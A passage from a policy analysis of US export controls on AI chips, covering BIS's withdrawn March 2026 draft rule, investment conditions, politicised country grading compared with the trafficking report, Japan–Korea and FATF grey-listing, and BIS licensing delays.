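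The evidence since then points towards tighter controls. Taiwan's economy minister told Bloomberg, without giving a date, that the government would add AI chips and servers to its own control list, making unauthorised exports to China a crime (*Тайвань рассматривает ужесточение ограничений на продажу чипов для искусственного интеллекта в Китай* (2026)). In 2025, while still in the second tier, Switzerland joined its main trade partners in committing to common principles for controlling sensitive technology. Neither case tests the risk well, since Taiwan had been treated generously and the Swiss commitment was not specifically about chipmaking tools.

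Relaxing controls openly would also hurt an ally, because BIS could remove it from the list of 33 countries whose toolmakers are exempt from the American licence requirement of December 2024.

Quiet non-cooperation is more likely. BIS revises its thresholds as technology changes, and each revision works better if the Dutch and Japanese governments adopt it too. A resentful government could take a year to study the next request, or keep letting its engineers service machines already in China. It could do so without announcing a change of policy, and US officials might struggle to tell reluctance from ordinary delay.

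A treaty could give countries secure access to chips in exchange for matching controls on chipmaking tools. The Netherlands and Japan would have strong positions in such a negotiation. Malaysia and Brazil have much less to offer, so they would probably get worse terms for the same chips.

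## What goes wrong when access is judged or negotiated?

In early 2026 BIS drafted a rule that would have made chip sales subject to negotiation with almost every buyer country, including allies. Terms would have depended on the size of the purchase, and the largest buyers might have had to invest in American data centres. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March without publishing it.

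### The draft of March 2026

Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis described the document on 5 March. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* counts the chips as Nvidia GB300s, each equal to about 3.8 H100s under the US measure.

| Purchase | The same in H100s | Terms in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | 3,800 | Exempt if the seller monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that stops them joining a larger cluster |
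| Up to 100,000 | 385,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | 770,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | 770,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centres, security guarantees, or both |

Some of these conditions tested buyers' conduct. Requiring software that stops chips from working together was a promising answer to shell companies, because 30 small orders are much less useful for training a large model if the chips can't be combined. But a smuggler might find a way to remove the software, and separate chips can still run finished models.

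The dispute over the draft became public at once. A White House official told Axios that it did not reflect what President Trump had said on export controls, and another official called it a "very, very early set of ideas" (*Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, 2026). But the draft was 129 pages long, was BIS's sixth version, and had already gone to the Office of Management and Budget, a step that needs the commerce secretary's signature. The Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its Gulf deals and would not bring back the AI Diffusion Rule, but someone in the industry called the draft "diffusion 2.0".

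Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the withdrawal notice gave no reason. A former official told Freifeld of Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected different views within the administration about how to combine AI supremacy with national security.

Three days later the department opened a new phase of a programme to promote exports. American companies can form groups that offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, models and software, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Officials review licences faster for the groups they select, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A buyer may therefore get its chips sooner by buying from a selected group.

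### Does an investment test security?

An investment condition tests whether a buyer has money. A sovereign wealth fund could meet it even if chips were being diverted from its data centres, while a Portuguese company that could account for every chip might fail because it didn't have billions to invest.

Alper and Nellis write that the largest buyers would need investment or security guarantees, while Tom's Hardware and Fudan University say they would need both. If investment alone were enough, a rich buyer could avoid the security check by investing. Requiring both would prevent that, but the investment requirement would reduce the number of buyers without making the remaining ones any safer.

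The condition has two reasonable defences. One is that the investment could work as a deposit. A fund that owns $10 billion of data centres in Texas has assets that US courts can reach, unlike most shell companies. But that would deter diversion only if a breach put the investment at risk, and none of the reports mentions such a term. The other defence is that investment keeps more of the world's computing power in the United States, which was also an aim of the AI Diffusion Rule. That may well be good for American security, but it doesn't prevent the diversion of chips sold abroad.

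Tom's Hardware reports that the Emirates had to invest a dollar in US AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent on their own. Such terms would cost other countries much less than the doubling of hardware prices that Tom's Hardware describes, because the buyer owns what it invests in. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips and puts another $10 billion into American data centres that earn 5% a year, when it could have earned 7% elsewhere. The condition costs it $200 million a year, or 2% of the chip purchase. Raising the second $10 billion is harder, especially in countries with less capital than the Emirates, such as Indonesia.

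Critics from both the United States and China objected to the bargaining. Saif Khan, a former security official in the Biden administration, told Alper and Nellis that the rule could help prevent diversion, but that its worldwide scope suggested that the United States wanted leverage over allies. Fudan University in Shanghai argues that foreign data centres would become something like American enclaves.

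Bargaining over chips can still serve security if the concession reduces a risk that the chips create. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, for example, would press the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. They warn against selling chips in exchange for promises to buy American soybeans, which would please farmers but leave the risk of diversion unchanged.

### Grades that follow the quarrel or the deal

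The US State Department's annual report on human trafficking shows how trade negotiations can influence a country's grade. The report grades governments on their efforts against trafficking, and Tier 3 is the lowest of its four grades. In June 2015 Congress gave President Obama a faster procedure for approving trade agreements, but barred its use for agreements with Tier 3 countries. Malaysia, one of 12 countries negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, was in Tier 3. On 27 July, the day before trade ministers from the 12 countries met in Hawaii, the State Department moved Malaysia up a grade.

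The department said that Malaysia had investigated and prosecuted more cases and was improving its law. But convictions had fallen from nine to three in a year, and in May Malaysian police had found 139 graves near abandoned trafficking camps on the Thai border. Reuters reported that August that the department's own trafficking experts had opposed the upgrade. According to Reuters, the experts disagreed with the department's diplomats over 17 countries that year and prevailed on three. The department denied that politics had decided any grade. Trade is still the most likely explanation for the upgrade, given the experts' objections and the timing, though the timing alone would prove little.

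The report covered 188 countries, so the diplomats overruled the experts on about 7% of the grades. Even that small share matters because the errors weren't random. The disputes included China and India as well as Malaysia. A grading system for chips would face the most pressure over similar countries, those that buy a lot of chips and have something else Washington wants.

Congress had made this worse by attaching a very large penalty to a Tier 3 grade. Keeping Malaysia in Tier 3 could have held up a 12-country agreement, so changing the grade was easier than accepting the delay. The American threat to cut off Taiwan in the 1980s was also hollow because the penalty was so large.

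Sometimes a government learns how another country will retaliate only after it has acted. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by a listed company. Within days China announced broad limits on American access to rare earth magnets and cited the rule partly to justify them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026. Washington then suspended the rule as part of a year-long trade truce. A small country could not retaliate like that, so a grading system may end up strict only with weak countries.

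A political dispute led Japan to downgrade South Korea's trade status in 2019. Japan keeps a list of trusted countries whose buyers can get most of its sensitive goods without a separate licence for each sale. In July 2019 it began to require individual licences for three chemicals that South Korean companies use to make chips and displays. In August it removed South Korea from the list, the first country it had ever removed. Japanese officials said that South Korea's export controls had gaps and that regular talks about them had lapsed. But the previous autumn, South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers, and Japanese officials also spoke of a loss of trust between the two countries.

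Japan may have had real concerns about South Korea's export controls, although the Peddling Peril Index for 2019 ranked South Korea 17th in the world and Japan 36th. Such rankings are a rough guide to how much a country leaks, and what happened next is better evidence. In 2020 South Korea amended its law to close the main gap that Japan had named and enlarged its export control staff, but Japan did not change its grade. Japan put South Korea back on the list in July 2023, three years after those repairs and four months after Seoul offered to compensate the labourers through a Korean fund.

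### Laws that nobody enforces

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created to fight money laundering, has a grading system that is better protected from this kind of pressure. It publishes 40 standards, and evaluators visit each country to check how well it meets them. A country with serious gaps that agrees to fix them goes on a "grey list" for closer monitoring. One that won't cooperate can go on a "black list".

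Grey-listing does not itself restrict any transaction, but foreign banks may decide that serving customers in a listed country is no longer worth the effort. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a study for the International Monetary Fund, found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was grey-listed. The study used quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and a statistical method called lasso to select which of many other influences to control for.

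A newer paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimates a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also compares flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, which helps to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the weaknesses that led to it, and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

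For an economy with a GDP of $100 billion a quarter, about the size of Malaysia's, the two studies imply a loss of $1.3 billion to $7.6 billion. The earlier research that Kida and Paetzold review is also mixed. One study of tax havens found little effect, while another, using payment records, found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments. A bad grade probably costs a country money, but the estimates vary too much to base a policy on any one figure.

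The pressure seems to work partly through local banks. UCLA's summary of *The Bankers' Blacklist*, a book by the political scientist Julia Morse, says that banks in listed countries lobby for new laws when foreign banks pull back. Data centre companies in Malaysia might do the same if the country's grade reduced their access to chips. But *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) says this depends on whether the grader is a credible judge of policy. If companies think a grade reflects a trade dispute, they will lobby for a trade deal instead of new laws.

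The share of countries whose laws and regulations satisfied the FATF rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% a decade later, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2022). The rise can't all be attributed to grey-listing, since countries also had other reasons to reform. Enforcement came much more slowly. Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* reports that 52% of countries had the laws needed to find out who really owns a company, but only 9% did so in practice.

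That gap matters for chips because smugglers also hide behind shell companies. Governments can pass laws faster than they can produce results, and enforcing those laws makes them enemies at home. The FATF has responded by giving more weight to results in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025. A chip test that started with Malaysia's permit law and never counted chips would repeat the FATF's early experience.

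Lagarda and Verastegui also found that inflows regained only 40% to 70% of what they had lost after a country left the grey list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. If the same is true of data centre investors, lifting a mistaken downgrade would not undo all the harm.

### Waiting for an answer

Judging cases one by one takes a lot of officials' time, and BIS's staff has shrunk by 101, or 19%, since 2024, according to Transport Topics. The unit that handles licences and writes rules has lost nearly a fifth of its people. An office that worked on policy towards particular countries and on cooperation with allies, which would have been a natural place to grade Singapore, has no staff. Congress has increased BIS's budget, but most of the new money is for enforcement.

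Several people in the same report said that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has also insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, or about 120 per working day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take Kessler six hours a day. In NPR's *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), republished by WXXI News, current and former employees said that fear of making the wrong decision was the reason for the personal screening. Someone familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that closer control had not caused a backlog, and blamed the lower output on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications.

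Figures for waiting times differ widely. The official figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* and, for fiscal 2023, from Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). The others come from a chip industry association and two surveys of exporters, CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* and Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026).

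| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malay Mail | All applications, fiscal 2023 | 38 days on average |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | All applications processed in 2024 | 60 days on average |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | All applications processed in 2025 | 62 days on average |
| Industry association, in Transport Topics | Chip licences for allies, first half of 2025 | 76 days on average |
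| CSIS | 31 exporters, early 2026 | 56% report an average above 180 days |
| Zheng | 31 companies, July 2026 | 66% have had licences pending for at least three months |

Both surveys probably make matters look worse than they are. Trade groups distributed them, exporters with a grievance are more likely to reply, and many respondents sell to China, where reviews are harder. The official average makes matters look better than they are because it leaves out pending applications. If BIS finishes 90 easy cases in 40 days each and leaves ten hard ones pending, it can report an average of 40 days no matter how long those ten have waited.

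The official figures suggest that much of the slowdown came before the present administration, since the average wait had already reached 60 days in 2024. That doesn't excuse the long waits since. By law BIS should decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, though the clock stops in some cases, such as when an applicant must supply more information.

A slow review may be justified if it stops harmful sales. A BIS spokesperson said in 2025 that the bureau would no longer "rubber-stamp" applications that raised grave security questions. BIS could support that claim by publishing how many AI chip applications it now refuses, and why.

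Delay also gives an advantage to companies with connections. Several exporters told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal ties to BIS officials just to learn where their applications stood. Kessler tells companies to call him if they want a licence approved, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. A large chip company can do that more easily than a reseller in Penang, and a call is not evidence of either company's security.

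Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe how applications get stuck. Four departments can vote to refuse an application or attach conditions, and disagreements can go up through several levels of officials, in theory as far as the president. Without a clear policy, officials at each level have a reason to pass the decision up. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026 and co-wrote the CSIS survey, said in the NPR story republished by WXXI News that shifts between restricting China and promoting exports had left BIS's leaders unsure which to pursue.

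### Buyers who expect to lose access

A company planning a data centre has to consider the chips it will need in four years as well as those it needs now. Suppose it would make $150 million if it could keep buying chips, and lose $300 million if Washington cut it off halfway. It should build only if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below one in three. Even a company with perfect records may decide not to build if it thinks access depends on the next trade negotiation. It could cite Samsung, which lost its validated status in China without any stated breach.

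Lenders face the same risk. Dechert warns that licensing limits can reduce the value of a data centre's collateral. A bank in Malaysia that seizes servers from a bankrupt operator may need a licence before it can transfer them to a buyer, so it will probably lend less against them.

Foreign customers of American suppliers got another warning in June 2026, when the administration suddenly put export controls on Anthropic's newest AI model, Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone until the start of July.

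Buyers switch suppliers when they can, as South Korea's chipmakers did after Japan restricted exports of three chemicals in 2019. They found other suppliers of one of these, hydrogen fluoride, and Korean imports of it from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2022. Japan kept most of its sales of the more advanced chemicals, which were harder to replace. AI chips are currently even harder to replace, so buyers are more likely to build less than to switch suppliers. That could change as China produces more AI chips.

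### Making a grade harder to bend

Published criteria, the usual remedy, are not enough. The trafficking report's standards are set out in law, but the test is whether a government is making "significant efforts", and officials who want to help a friendly government can nearly always find some. Measuring the share of chips missing in a random count would leave officials less discretion. Evidence from spies or open investigations will have to stay secret, but BIS could still publish its other measurements.

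Independent assessors would help only if their superiors could not overrule them in private. The trafficking experts were independent enough to object, but outsiders learned of their objections through leaks. BIS could publish the assessors' grade next to the final one, with the commerce secretary required to explain any difference in writing. A president might still favor a military ally at the expense of an accurate grade, but the public would know.

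Fixed review dates would make it harder to time a grade to suit a negotiation. The trafficking report usually came out in June, but the 2015 report appeared in late July, after Congress had passed the trade law. With regular dates, South Korea could also have asked for a new grade in 2021 based on its amended law.

Smaller penalties would reduce the temptation to cheat. For example, a country might face more inspections if 2% of its chips are missing, a limit on new orders at 4%, and the loss of access to large shipments only at 8%. No single penalty would then be worth a diplomatic crisis. But a government might decide to tolerate the first two penalties for years.

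An appeal should be decided by someone who did not make the original decision. Under BIS's rules, the under secretary decides licence appeals, which made sense when under secretaries rarely looked at individual applications. If Kessler reviews nearly all of them, a company's appeal goes back to the person who reviewed its application. A panel from the other reviewing departments would be fairer, if it saw the whole file. GAO has recommended that BIS give those departments all the relevant information and consult them before changing a licence's conditions, and the Commerce Department agreed.

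Delays need a different remedy. CSIS suggests leaving routine cases to career staff and having an outside body check whether BIS meets its deadlines. A bill described by Congress Docket would make BIS report quarterly to Congress on the number of applications received, approved, refused and still waiting, the stage the waiting cases had reached, and the average and median times for each country. Counting the waiting cases would remove the main flaw in the official average. A 2025 law already requires annual reports, but only on inspections and on applications involving blacklisted companies, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

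### Lists are political too

Fixed lists are political too. BIS never explained why it left Poland out of the top tier in 2025, and the Emirates moved to a better country group after helping the United States in a war. Nuclear suppliers made an exception for India because it was a partner and a large market. Politics can influence a fixed list when officials write or amend it. It can also influence a graded system at every review, and a negotiated system has almost no protection from it. But when grades follow a published standard, it is possible to show that one is wrong, which can't be done when a country is simply left off a list.

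To find out which system is worse, researchers would need a measure of leakage that doesn't depend on either one, such as random counts of chips. They could then compare countries with equal leakage. Suppose 20 countries each lose about 1% of their chips, and ten of them have recently signed a trade or investment deal with Washington. If nine of those ten have easy access and only four of the others do, the gap is 50 percentage points. Researchers could calculate this gap for a fixed list and for a graded system, and politics would matter more in the system with the larger gap. They would have to allow for other differences, since countries that sign deals may also be richer or closer allies.

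The comparison should also cover how long mistakes last. Malaysia's trafficking grade did not return to Tier 3 until 2021, six years after the disputed upgrade, and South Korea waited about three years after it changed its law. Poland's place in the middle tier lasted four months before BIS dropped the whole rule, so it is weak evidence of how quickly officials correct a list they mean to keep.

Nobody has the chip counts yet, but BIS could start collecting the rest of the evidence now. It could record what its licensing staff recommend for each large application from Singapore, Malaysia and the other three countries before anyone senior sees the application. Auditors could later check how often the leadership overruled the staff, and whether a deal was under negotiation at the time.
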